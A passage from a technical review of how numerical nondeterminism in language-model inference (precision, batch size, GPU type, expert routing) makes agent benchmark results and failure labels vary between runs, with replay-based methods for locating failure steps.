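| A100 varies more than L40S | 38 |
| Batch size 8 varies more than batch size 32 | 37 |
| Four GPUs vary more than two, on L40S | 32 |
| Four GPUs vary more than two, on A100 | 8 |

The GPU-count claim fails because the A100 results contradict it about as strongly as the L40S results support it. The other two patterns are consistent but small, typically around a tenth, and they don't hold for accuracy. For example, the spread in the Qwen-based reasoning model's AIME24 accuracy in BF16 was 11.8 points on the L40S and 5.4 on the A100, although the A100 is supposed to be less stable.

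The figure for batch size 8 is the spread across GPU types and counts with the batch size held at 8, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing the batch size.

This may be why *Beyond Reproducibility* found the opposite trend, with token probabilities varying more in larger batches for every model and GPU. The study ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16 on one GPU at a time. It tested ten general-knowledge questions, running each one 50 times alongside randomly chosen other questions in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16.

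In this design, the batch size and GPU stay fixed and only the accompanying requests change. The lengths of those requests might affect the output, though their content shouldn't. When a short request finishes, the batch can shrink, which changes the shape of the matrices the kernels receive. A batch of 16 can shrink in many more ways than a batch of 2. The study proposes two other explanations, memory contention and differences in parallel execution, but does not test either.

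*Beyond Reproducibility* measured variation on NVIDIA's A100, RTX A6000 and H200 and, for the first time in such a study, Huawei's Ascend 910. The size of the variation was almost the same on all four. It also barely changed between the versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million and 12 billion parameters. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, but the study tracked the ten most likely tokens at each position, and most of those have probabilities near zero, which can hardly change. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied much more. The study compared each device only with itself, so its results don't show how often an A100 and an Ascend 910 would produce different text.

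### Exact repeats within fixed settings

If rounding differences come only from the configuration, keeping the entire configuration constant should remove them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this on rented NVIDIA GPUs with two standard inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without turning on any determinism settings. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. Repeated runs gave bitwise identical results as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. Results also matched exactly between A100s rented from different companies.

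The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to small integers. Cankaya traced the variation to atomic adds. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, gave varying results with a kernel that used atomic adds and identical results with one that didn't.

Cankaya then wrote a program that calculates the GPU's output on a CPU. For blocks of Qwen3-4B, it matched every bit of the intermediate results on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. The program has no GPU threads to schedule, so it could not have matched if thread timing affected the sums. This is stronger evidence against the thread-scheduling explanation than repeatability alone. The repeatability tests also provide evidence against that explanation for models split over several GPUs.

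Changing the batch size usually changed the result. During prompt processing, however, batch size stopped mattering above about 4,000 tokens, apparently because the software used a single kernel beyond that point. During generation, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, but this became rarer as the text grew longer. Splitting the model's layers across two or four GPUs, with each GPU running its own layers in turn, gave the same results as using one GPU.

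Software updates can also change a model's internal values. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, changed them by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. Cankaya ranks number format as the largest influence, followed by the method of computing attention and then the GPU model, with batch size among the smaller ones. The ranking is rough, but it is more useful here than the stability figures from Yuan and colleagues because it rests on direct comparisons between settings.

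### Precision and final answers

*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how precision affects final answers. The study ran five models on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems, using an A100, an H100 and AMD's MI300X, and compared each answer with the one from an H100 in FP32. Averaged over the three GPUs, 8% to 17% of answers differed in BF16, 4% to 6% in FP16, and at most 0.01% in FP32. Larger models were not clearly more stable. In BF16, 9.7% of Qwen3's answers differed at 8 billion parameters, 8.0% at 14 billion and 9.2% at 32 billion.

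These differences are relative to an FP32 reference, not between two GPUs that both use BF16. Two such GPUs might change the same answers in the same way, or they might change different answers, so the rate at which their answers differ from each other could be lower or higher.

Zhu and colleagues found that most kernels add in FP32 even when the model runs in BF16. The large rounding errors appear when a kernel writes its result to memory in 16 bits. To test this, they ran a model in FP32 and cut off mantissa bits only at those writes. The more bits they kept, the fewer answers changed, and the changes nearly vanished well before all 23 mantissa bits were kept.

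They conclude that differences between GPUs are "strictly a kernel boundary problem", which goes too far. Two GPUs that computed the same sums and rounded them in the same way would agree, so the order of additions has to create a difference first. Two sums that differ only in the last bit of FP32 end up a whole BF16 step apart if they fall on either side of a BF16 rounding boundary.

### Mixture-of-experts models

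Yuan and colleagues tested only dense models, in which every token passes through all of the weights. Many larger models are mixtures of experts. In these, a small component called a router scores a set of subnetworks ("experts") in each layer and sends each token to the few with the highest scores.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) argues that the mixture-of-experts design amplifies rounding errors. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the token then goes through different weights. In *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026), processing prompts in a batch instead of singly changed the set of experts in about 6% of the Moonlight model's routing decisions on those prompts. Nearly as many changed without batching when the model processed a prompt in pieces instead of in one pass.

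But routers don't make the computation random. In Cankaya's tests, repeated runs of three mixture-of-experts models (Qwen3-30B-A3B, GLM-4.6 and a DeepSeek coding model) matched bit for bit with contexts of about 120,000 tokens. Runs of Kimi-K2-Thinking differed, but Cankaya traced the differences to atomic adds in the code that unpacks its compressed weights, not to the router.

Neither the Moonlight comparison nor Cankaya's tests counted how many answers changed, so it remains unclear whether switching GPUs is more likely to change a large mixture-of-experts model's answer than a dense model's.

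### A false alarm from a date

All of these comparisons assume that the prompt stays the same. In Cooper and colleagues' study, the date in the Llama 3.2 template changed the prompt and produced up to 37.6% apparent divergence between GPUs. The artefact was hard to recognise because it looked like numerical noise, appearing both between GPUs and between seeds on a single GPU. But it affected the ordinary BF16 system and the systems designed to prevent divergence alike, which rounding error should not do. The study's other two models have no date in their templates and were unaffected. The coding prompt that Yuan and colleagues print for Llama-3.1 contains a fixed date, 26 July 2024, so their coding results for that model probably don't have this problem.

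A simple safeguard is to save the exact input tokens of every run and check that they match before comparing outputs. This matters even more for agents, whose prompts often include times, file paths and directory listings.

### From single answers to agents

Because these experiments hold the input constant, they can show that the serving configuration causes outputs to change. The evidence is especially strong for precision, because outputs diverge less as the number of mantissa bits rises. The experiments provide much weaker evidence about how much GPU type, GPU count or batch size affects accuracy, because a few changed answers on a small benchmark can obscure the effect.

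None of these experiments tests an agent. In each one, the model answers a single prompt, and nothing outside the model responds to what it writes. If a token changes in an agent's output, the agent may run a different command and get a different result, and the two runs then differ in their inputs as well as their rounding. The environment can also make the runs converge again, for example when an error message leads both to the same fix. Single-answer experiments can't show how often either happens. The most precise ones exclude both effects by design, because *Beyond Reproducibility* stops comparing at the first changed token and Cankaya feeds the same tokens to both runs.

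An agent's serving configuration is also harder to hold constant. While a tool runs, the model's server handles other requests, and the agent's next request may join a batch of a different size. To repeat such a run bit for bit on the same hardware and software, an evaluator would need every tool result and the batch size at every step of generation.

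## Repeated agent runs and changes in tool calls

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories to measure how much an agent's results vary when nothing is deliberately changed between runs. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The agent edits the code to resolve an issue, and automated tests check whether it succeeded.

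They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and Devstral-2 (a coding model with 123 billion parameters). They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features. A scaffold is the program that runs an agent's loop and defines its tools. Each combination of model and scaffold ran ten times on all 500 tasks at temperature 0, and ten more times at the temperature the model's developers recommend. Trajectories averaged 31 tool calls.

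The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation across ten runs, in percentage points:

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
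| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0. Ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, so the ranges and the standard deviations are two measures of the same spread. Bjarnason and colleagues also use this spread to work out how many runs a comparison needs.

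Greedy decoding did not make the scores more repeatable. In every row, the standard deviation at temperature 0 is at least as large as the one with sampling. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the expected drop. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 and 15 points lower with greedy decoding.

### How many tasks change their result

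A standard deviation of one or two points sounds small, but it conceals many more changes in individual tasks. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). As with the AIME24 scores, the variance of a score over N independent tasks is the average of p(1 − p) divided by N. The share of tasks on which two runs disagree is then

2N × (standard deviation)²

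With 500 tasks and the standard deviations at temperature 0, this comes to between 10% and 32% of tasks. The 32% figure is probably too high, because it would require Qwen3-32B to have nearly the same chance of success on every task.

Over ten runs at temperature 0, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of tasks per attempt, but the share it solved at least once in five attempts was 24.9 points higher. A deterministic agent would have no such gap, since it would get the same result every time. Each task can add at most 0.62 of a task to the gap, which happens when the agent solves it in three of the ten runs. So at least 40% of the 500 tasks must have had both successes and failures, although the overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points.

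### Where the runs split

On nano-agent with sampling, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 for DeepSWE-preview and token 9 for Qwen3-32B, counting from the end of the shared prompt. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), the medians were 56 and 32, a delay of a sentence or two in trajectories thousands of tokens long.

If every token were equally likely to change, those medians would mean that 1.2% and 2.1% of tokens change. Chu and colleagues measured 0.3% to 1.3% when batch size changed, so these agents are near the top of that range or above it. One possible reason is that the opening lines of a plan can be worded in many equally good ways, which would make near-ties more common there.

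Because the runs split so early, tool results are unlikely to have caused the first difference. A model that reasons before it acts will usually not have called a tool by token 32 or 56. Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview also ran on A100s throughout, with the same prompts and settings. The most likely cause is therefore rounding, probably because batch sizes changed as other agents started and finished their tool calls. The environment can still add differences later in the trajectory.

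### One word in a Django task

Bjarnason and colleagues examine in detail two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task, using nano-agent at temperature 0. The task comes from the web framework Django and asks for a new method that lets programmers loop directly over the pages of its Paginator class. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning and first differed at token 94.

| Stage | Failed run | Successful run |
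|---|---|---|
| Changed wording | "Let me search for the Paginator class" | "Let me check the Django source code" |
| First tool call | a text search in one file, `django/core/paginator.py` | a text search in the whole `django/core/` directory |
| Tool result | matches from that file only | matches from across the directory |
| Patch | the new method in the wrong place, which breaks the file's Python syntax | the new method in the right place |
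| Outcome label | failure | success |

"Search" and "check" are equally sensible ways to begin, but a different plan followed each word. In the failed run, the model searched for the file only at an assumed path, while in the successful run it searched more widely. The search commands returned different text, which became part of the model's input.

Bjarnason and colleagues say that the broader search led to a more careful analysis of the code. That is plausible but hard to establish from two runs. The failed run guessed the right file but later chose the wrong place to insert the method. Perhaps runs that begin with "search" fail more often on this task, or perhaps both openings succeed equally often and this run failed by chance. Distinguishing these possibilities would require restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94 and comparing the success rates.

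The two runs show that the same model, prompt and greedy setting can produce both labels. A researcher who had only the failed trajectory might conclude that the model can't place a method correctly in this file, although it did so in the other run.

They also predict, but have not shown, that longer tasks will vary more, because small differences would have more time to grow. But once two runs have split at token 50, how much their outcomes vary depends on how close the agent's chance of success is to one half, and a longer task does not necessarily bring it closer.

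### Weather tools that never change

In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) built a Polish tool-use benchmark to study compressed models. A model answers weather questions by calling five tools that read from a fixed table of 52 cities. The tools use no clock or network, so the environment can't cause any differences between runs. Prejzner ran three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters, each at six levels of weight compression between 8 and 2 bits, under greedy decoding on an RTX 4090.

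Ten of the tasks appear twice in the benchmark. The two copies have the same prompt, tools and step limit, and differ only in how strictly the program grades the final answer, so they should produce the same text. Across three models and six compression levels there are 180 pairs, and the output was identical in 100 of them. In 43 of the other 80, the output differed at the first step. In the remaining 37, it matched for at least one full step and differed later.

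Prejzner also checked how these differences affected grades. For Bielik-11B, the largest model, the text differed in 15 of 60 pairs. In 5 of those 15, one copy passed and the other failed for reasons unrelated to the stricter grading. In one of these five, one copy included the wrapper that marks a tool call and the other omitted it. Because the tools always return the same result for the same call, this is better evidence than the Django case that numerical differences alone can change an agent's tool call and its label. However, the numbers are small, and the models were compressed, which could make such format errors more common.

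A later rerun seems to suggest the opposite. Prejzner repeated 80 trajectories on another machine setup, with a newer driver and CUDA 12.8 instead of 12.6, but the same GPU type and inference program version. All 80 matched the originals in text, token count and grade.

Prejzner suggests that the output may depend on a prompt's position in the run rather than on chance. For example, an inference program might keep values from the previous request and process only the part of the new prompt that differs. The number of tokens it processes at once, and hence the matrix shapes, would then depend on the previous request. Nobody has tested this explanation here, but it would account for both results. Repeating a whole run in the same order would reproduce everything, while the same prompt at another point in the run could produce different text.

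If task order affects a model's outputs, an exact rerun is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. An evaluator could reproduce every label in a benchmark by running the tasks in the same order, and still get different labels after shuffling them.

### Live desktops

Agents that operate a desktop computer face a different problem, because the screen changes between runs. Most of the evidence comes from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent looks at screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard, and a program checks the computer's final state.

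Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-HARVEST*, reset the same OSWorld task twice, a minute apart, and found that even the first screenshots differed. Clocks, notifications, cursor animations, web content and the smoothing of edges had changed. During a run, loading times and unexpected dialogs can change the effect of the same click. In one of their examples, two runs took the same first four steps, differed at the fifth and received opposite scores.

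Yang and colleagues ran six models three times each on 361 tasks. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks got a score of zero in one run and a positive score in another. GPT-5's rate was 12.4%, near the low end of that range. They attribute the variation to small differences on screen that redirect later actions, but the model's output could also have varied even when the screen was identical, and their runs don't distinguish between the two causes.

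Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, came closer to separating the two. They compared ordinary sampling with temperature 0 and batch-invariant inference, which should remove both random sampling and the effect of batch size. The table gives the percentage of OSWorld tasks solved in an average run and the percentage solved in all three runs:

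| Model | Sampling: average run | Sampling: all three | Deterministic: average run | Deterministic: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 16.6 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6 | 12.5 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3 | 15.2 | 29.0 | 20.5 |

The last two columns would be equal if the whole system were deterministic, but they differ by 8 to 13 points. A task solved in one of three runs adds a third of a task to that gap, and a task solved in two adds two thirds, so at least 12% to 19% of tasks had mixed results. Yang and colleagues found about the same rate without controlling the inference. If the batch-invariant kernels worked as intended, most of the variation on a live desktop comes from something other than batch size.

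Giving the agent a fixed plan in every run, on top of deterministic decoding, did not close the gap either. In another test, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made purely cosmetic changes to the desktop, and the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's barely changed.

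Clearer instructions had a much larger effect. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the grading program would accept, GPT-5's share rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. An ambiguous task leaves several reasonable paths, and the grader may accept only one. A small disturbance in the arithmetic or on the screen can then determine which path the agent takes. The wording of the task therefore partly determines whether a change in the agent's path also changes the label.

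### Five stable runs of GPT-6 Astra

Some agents score consistently across runs, even on a live desktop. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks at its low reasoning setting. It scored 90.8% (±1.8 points) and averaged 89.5 ± 2.2 seconds per task.

On 50 tasks, 1.8 points is less than one task. The formula used above for the coding agents gives an estimated disagreement rate of about 3% between two of these runs, or one or two of the 50 tasks. This estimate is rough because the score includes partial credit and there were only five runs. For comparison, Yang and colleagues found a 12.4% rate of mixed results over three runs for GPT-5, which corresponds to about 8% between two runs.

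A high score leaves less room for disagreement between runs, but it only partly explains Astra's consistency. If Astra had the same 90.8% chance of solving each task, two runs would disagree on about 17% of them. Instead, it seems to solve most tasks almost every time and to have trouble with the same few. It may still take different actions in each run.

### When the cause can't be traced to hardware

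None of these agent experiments compares two types of GPU, and for several of them, only the company running the model could do so. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5 run on their developer's servers, and Bjarnason and colleagues used Devstral-2 through Mistral's hosted service. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with personal files, warns that commercial services don't fully reveal how they serve a model, and that its own agents' behavior may vary even when the prompt and all visible settings stay fixed. A user can't tell whether two requests ran on different GPUs, in batches of different sizes or on different software versions.

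In a live environment, two GPUs could produce different trajectories even if they computed exactly the same logits, because a slower GPU gives applications more time to load between the model's actions. Aggarwal and colleagues built a fast connection to the desktop that returns a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, where ordinary systems take two to three seconds. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" dialog, and the screenshot came back before the dialog had appeared. A screenshot taken 5.8 seconds later, with no action in between, showed the dialog.

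*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so all the variation comes from the model. However, it samples at temperature 1.0, so the effects of rounding cannot be separated from those of random sampling.

Other evaluators assume that the GPU doesn't matter. *ToolFailBench* (2026), which classifies the tool-use failures of agents on 1,000 tasks, ran its models at temperature 0 on a mixture of H100 and H200 GPUs and states that hardware differences "affect serving throughput only". For this pair the assumption may be nearly right, because the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that variants of the A100 agreed bit for bit on Llama-3.1-8B, while the RTX A6000 gave different results. But the H200's extra memory also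 allows larger batches, and batch size alone can change a token.

That study ran all the conditions for a given test item on the same device, so that a difference between devices could not be mistaken for a difference between conditions. Agent evaluators could take the same precaution.

### Does a second GPU change the final tool call?

No one appears to have measured how often an agent's final tool call changes with the type of GPU. One could measure this directly by giving the agent the same prompt and recorded tool results on two types of GPU, letting it generate its final call on each, and counting how often the tool name or arguments differ.

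*What Does a Harness Repair?* offers the closest substitute for a test with repeated agent runs, a comparison of outputs from an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. Both GPUs ran batch-invariant kernels, so batch size can't explain why 58% of token sequences differed. When SmolLM3-3B was rerun on the same kind of GPU, it gave the same parsed answer to all 799 test questions. But both comparisons used single answers to benchmark questions, without tools.

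Judging from the other evidence, an agent that runs in BF16 for thousands of tokens will almost certainly produce different text on two types of GPU. But in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, reruns on a single type of GPU already diverged within about the first 60 tokens, so switching to another type can hardly make runs diverge much sooner. On an ordinary server with changing batch sizes, the share of labels that differ between GPU types should therefore be close to the share that differ between reruns on one type, unless the agent is systematically better on one type of GPU. None of the evidence so far suggests a large difference of that kind.

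If the evaluator has already removed the effect of batch size, however, reruns on one GPU would match as long as the tools behaved identically, and any change on a second GPU would be due to the hardware. Evaluators who have taken the most care over repeatability would therefore find a change of GPU easiest to notice.

#### Why the last call can change after the earlier ones match

Matching text early in a trajectory does little to prevent later differences. In the formula from Cooper and colleagues, each new token is another chance for the numerical shift to exceed the decision margin. If 0.3% of tokens change and an agent writes 100 tokens before each of ten tool calls, the text of any one step has a 26% chance of diverging between runs. The chance for the tenth step is still 26% even if the first nine matched exactly.

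The 37 pairs in Prejzner's benchmark that matched for at least a full step before splitting are examples of this. The shifts don't change the output while the margins are wide. When the model reaches a close decision, such as whether to run the tests again or submit the patch, a shift no larger than the earlier ones is enough to change the tool call.

#### Why different text often leads to the same call

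A near-tie in ordinary prose is often between two ways to phrase the same thought. The program that runs the agent executes only the tool call, not the prose around it. The call has a fixed format, a short list of possible tools, and arguments that often come straight from the task.

In ten of Bielik-11B's 15 differing pairs, the change in text didn't change the pass or fail grade. Some of these ten may have involved different tool calls that led to the same grade, so they don't show how often the calls stayed the same. Even when the first call is the same, the different wording stays in the model's input and can influence a later step.

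A change in the final tool call between runs is a poor proxy for a change in the outcome label. Many coding agents end with a call that submits the patch, and that call can be identical in two runs that edited different lines, even if only one passes the tests. Two agents can also end with different commands and both succeed. A study would need to record both the last call that changes the environment and the last call overall, and report the outcome labels separately.

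## Relabelling experiments on failed trajectories

An outcome label describes one recorded run. In the Django example, the failed run left a file with broken Python syntax, and it remains a failure even though another run of the same model solved the task. A rerun can't make a correct label wrong. Errors enter when researchers apply the label to something other than the run it came from, which can happen in four ways:

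- They attach it to the task. One failed run doesn't establish that the model can't solve the task.
- They attach it to a prefix, the part of the trajectory up to some step. The agent may still have had a good chance of success at that point.
- They generate the text again to collect the model's activations but keep the old label. The new text may lead to a different outcome.
- They infer which step caused the failure from a single continuation, which may have succeeded or failed by luck.

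*ActProbe* (2026), a study of failure detectors for robots, trains on prefix labels, which mark every moment of a failed episode as a failure. The study also tried labels that rise gradually over the episode, and neither version was consistently better at predicting which episodes would fail. But that test compares predictions with the final outcome, so it can't show whether the early labels were right.

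A run can also succeed after an early mistake. In *Prefix Executability* (2026), an agent based on Llama-4 Maverick made an invalid tool call in 190 of 200 episodes, and 138 of those 190 still succeeded. An agent can recover, for example, by looking up a missing identifier after the environment rejects its attempt to delete a contact. Labelling each episode a failure at its first invalid call would be wrong for 73% of those 190 episodes.

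### How often two runs disagree

Two runs of a task with success probability p have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9, and zero when the agent always or never succeeds.

The value of p depends on what can vary between runs. With greedy decoding, a fixed GPU type, fixed batch sizes and identical tool results, every rerun has the same outcome, so p is 0 or 1. If batch sizes follow the traffic on the server, p is the success rate over those batch sizes. Random sampling adds another source of variation. An estimate of p therefore needs to be reported with the serving configuration and sampling settings.

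Bjarnason and colleagues found a median run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points on 500 tasks. If the tasks are independent, 2 × 500 × 0.015² = 22.5% of them, or about 112 tasks, would change outcome between two runs, although the overall scores would typically differ by only about two points. If something such as an overloaded server made many tasks fail together, the score would vary more and this calculation would overstate the number of changed labels.

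In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified. The agent sampled at temperature 0.7, so its runs differed because of random draws as well as any rounding differences.

| Successes in 8 runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
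| Number of tasks | 28 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 77 |

The agent succeeded in 68% of runs. If it had the same chance on every task, two runs would disagree on 43% of them. The actual figure from these counts is 10.8%, because the agent always solved 77 tasks and never solved 28. (The paper lists 0.51 as "pass@8", but that is the share of tasks solved in all eight runs, or pass^8. The agent solved 81% at least once.)

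Failures were less repeatable than successes. Another run of the same task succeeded after 17% of failures and failed after 8% of successes. If a researcher regenerated this agent's text to collect activations but kept the old labels, about one in six examples labelled "failure" would therefore come from a successful run.

Shen and colleagues graded 46 patches a second time and got the same result for all of them, so the software tests used for grading don't explain the disagreement.

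If 11% of this agent's tasks were labelled differently after a change of GPU, the difference would be no larger than expected from running the agent twice on the same GPU. To tell whether the GPU matters, an evaluator needs to compare success rates over repeated runs on each type of GPU.

### Failures that don't recur

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had to remove many unstable failures before they could study the causes of the rest. They used a deterministic simulation of an online retailer, in which nondeterministic agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records.

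They started with 124 clean failures and had the agent attempt each task twice more. In 78 cases, the agent failed at least two of the three attempts. They restarted each of those 78 runs five times from just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund, repeated the action the agent had taken there, and let it continue. They kept a failure only if at most one of the five restarts succeeded, which left 62, half of the original 124.

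They applied the opposite rule to 65 successful runs, requiring at least four successes in five restarts, and 41 passed. Five restarts are still a rough test, because a run with a 30% chance of success on each restart would be labelled a stable failure 53% of the time.

How often failures recur depends heavily on the tasks. Canale and Soulis cite a result from SymTrace, a replay system, in which plain reruns fixed only 6.9% of failures, compared with 17% for the coding agent. When tasks are far beyond an agent's ability, many of its failures will recur almost every time.

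### Measuring where success was lost

Even if a task usually succeeds, a particular run can reach a state from which the agent almost never recovers. Shen and colleagues measure this with a prefix value, V(h_t), the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from the first t steps. Before the first step, this equals the task's success probability p. After the last step of a failed run, it is zero. The loss at step t is

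Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

The losses across the steps of a failed run add up to p, so if the agent normally solves a task half the time, they total 50 percentage points.

Shen and colleagues estimate the curve in four stages:

1. They rebuild the recorded state by running the commands again in a fresh container and checking the outputs and changed files against the record. They drop the trajectory at the first mismatch. This worked for 70 of 94 trajectories. Most of the others had printed values that change each time, such as random tokens.
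2. They continue the run eight times from every fifth step up to step 50 and from every tenth step after that, using new seeds and the remaining step budget.
3. If the success rates at two neighbouring points differ by at least 25 percentage points, they test points in between until they have narrowed the drop to one step. They then increase the sample to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop.
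4. They look for a "point of no return", the earliest step after which they can put the chance of success below 15% with 95% confidence. Twenty-four continuations without a success are enough.

The 47 trajectories in the main study took 15,576 continuations, an average of 331 each.

In one example, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library matplotlib. Nine of 32 continuations started after step 5 succeeded, but none of the 32 started after step 6 did. Step 6 was only a file search, but the agent had decided that the fault lay in a different class and never recovered.

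Only 17 of the 47 failures had a drop like this, in which one step accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, success became less likely over many steps. In one run on the mathematics library SymPy, 6 of 8 continuations from step 5 still succeeded, but the run reached the point of no return at step 28 after a series of smaller losses. A label that names one failure step describes such a run poorly.

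Even hundreds of continuations may not be enough to identify the right step. When Shen and colleagues simulated repetitions of their procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time.

They also repeated 30 of their eight-run estimates with new seeds, and 21 matched exactly. But in 15 of those 21, both estimates were zero, at points where the run was usually already lost. Of the other 15 estimates, only 6 matched, and one fell from 75% to 38%.

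Running only one continuation from each point would be far less reliable. Suppose a step has no effect and the agent has a 50% chance of success both before and after it. There is a 25% chance that the continuation from before the step succeeds and the one from after it fails. Testing 60 such steps this way would wrongly identify about 15 of them as causes of failure.

The step budget also affects the labels. In the main study, 31% of continuations ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave the agent a full budget from each restart in ten trajectories, the largest drop moved later in four of them, so some runs that seem unrecoverable only need more steps.

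*Before the Fall* also found that many failures have no identifiable starting point. Using small models on a single GPU, it compared the chance of failure from different prefixes with the chance from the beginning. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a later prefix from which failure became more likely, 5 were likely to fail from the start, and 7 were unstable under replay. The paper recommends reporting the uncertainty instead of choosing a failure step for every run.

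### Why one step has a range of effects

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) takes a similar approach. The software keeps the steps before step k, reruns the model's decision at k, and lets the agent continue. It does this many times. The model's output may differ at step k and at every later step, so the result is a distribution of outcomes. Shah therefore reports the effect of a step as a change in the probability of failure, with a confidence interval.

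Shah gives numerical nondeterminism as one reason not to assume that a model will repeat its recorded actions. *Causal Agent Replay* instead uses an action-match rate to measure how faithfully the model repeats them, but gives no value for this rate. It reports that a local model handling one stream of requests with a fixed seed replayed exactly, as expected if changes in batch size cause the variation.

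Redoing an early decision also gives the agent another chance at every later decision, so an irrelevant early step can seem to have caused the failure. To avoid this, Shah chooses the point of commitment, the latest step at which a new decision still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome.

Shah measures the same curve as Shen and colleagues, because a new decision at step k starts from the first k − 1 steps and the resulting success rate is V(h_{k−1}). But Shen and colleagues choose the step with the largest drop, while Shah chooses the step where the last chance to recover disappears. In the matplotlib run, both are at step 6. In the SymPy run, the largest drop is also at step 6, but the last chance disappears near step 28. The two rules can therefore give the same run different failure-step labels even with perfect measurements.

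Neither rule works well if two mistakes cause a failure only in combination. For these cases, Shah uses Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. In a simulated three-step run with two joint causes, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the causes and about zero to the irrelevant step. Shah validated the methods on simulations with known causes, so their accuracy on real agent failures is unknown.

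#### A placebo for corrected actions

To test a proposed correction, researchers must keep the history before the change the same. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) explains that in systems where several models exchange reports, rerunning everything makes the earlier models write different reports, which could change the outcome. The study therefore starts each comparison from one frozen prefix, although the model calls after that point can still vary.

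Canale and Soulis use a placebo to account for variation after the replaced action. They replace an action and continue the run five times, then repeat the agent's original action and continue five times. The correction's score is the difference between the two success rates. If the corrected action leads to three successes and the original action to two, the correction is credited with 20 percentage points instead of 60. One successful continuation after a correction would not show how often the agent recovers without it.

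On the 62 stable failures, the original agents succeeded in 3.5% of restarts. The best of 13 diagnosing models raised the success rate by 51.3 points by replacing one action per run. Changing a single action can therefore prevent a failure that otherwise recurs almost every time.

### Agreement between judges on the failure step

Running hundreds of continuations takes a lot of compute, so most failure-step labels come from a person or language model reading the trajectory. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) defines an error as a decision that changes the state of the task, is wrong given the evidence available at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task.

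The last condition concerns what would have happened later, which a reader can't observe in one trajectory. The study also counts runs that succeeded after a labelled mistake, so success must still have been possible after those mistakes.

Shen and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a version of this definition and had them judge 47 failed trajectories and 10 successful ones, without showing them the outcomes. The models judged a subset of 20 trajectories three times.

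| Judge | Same answer all three times | "No mistake" in a failed run | Found a mistake in a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 of 20 | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 of 20 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 5 of 20 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 |

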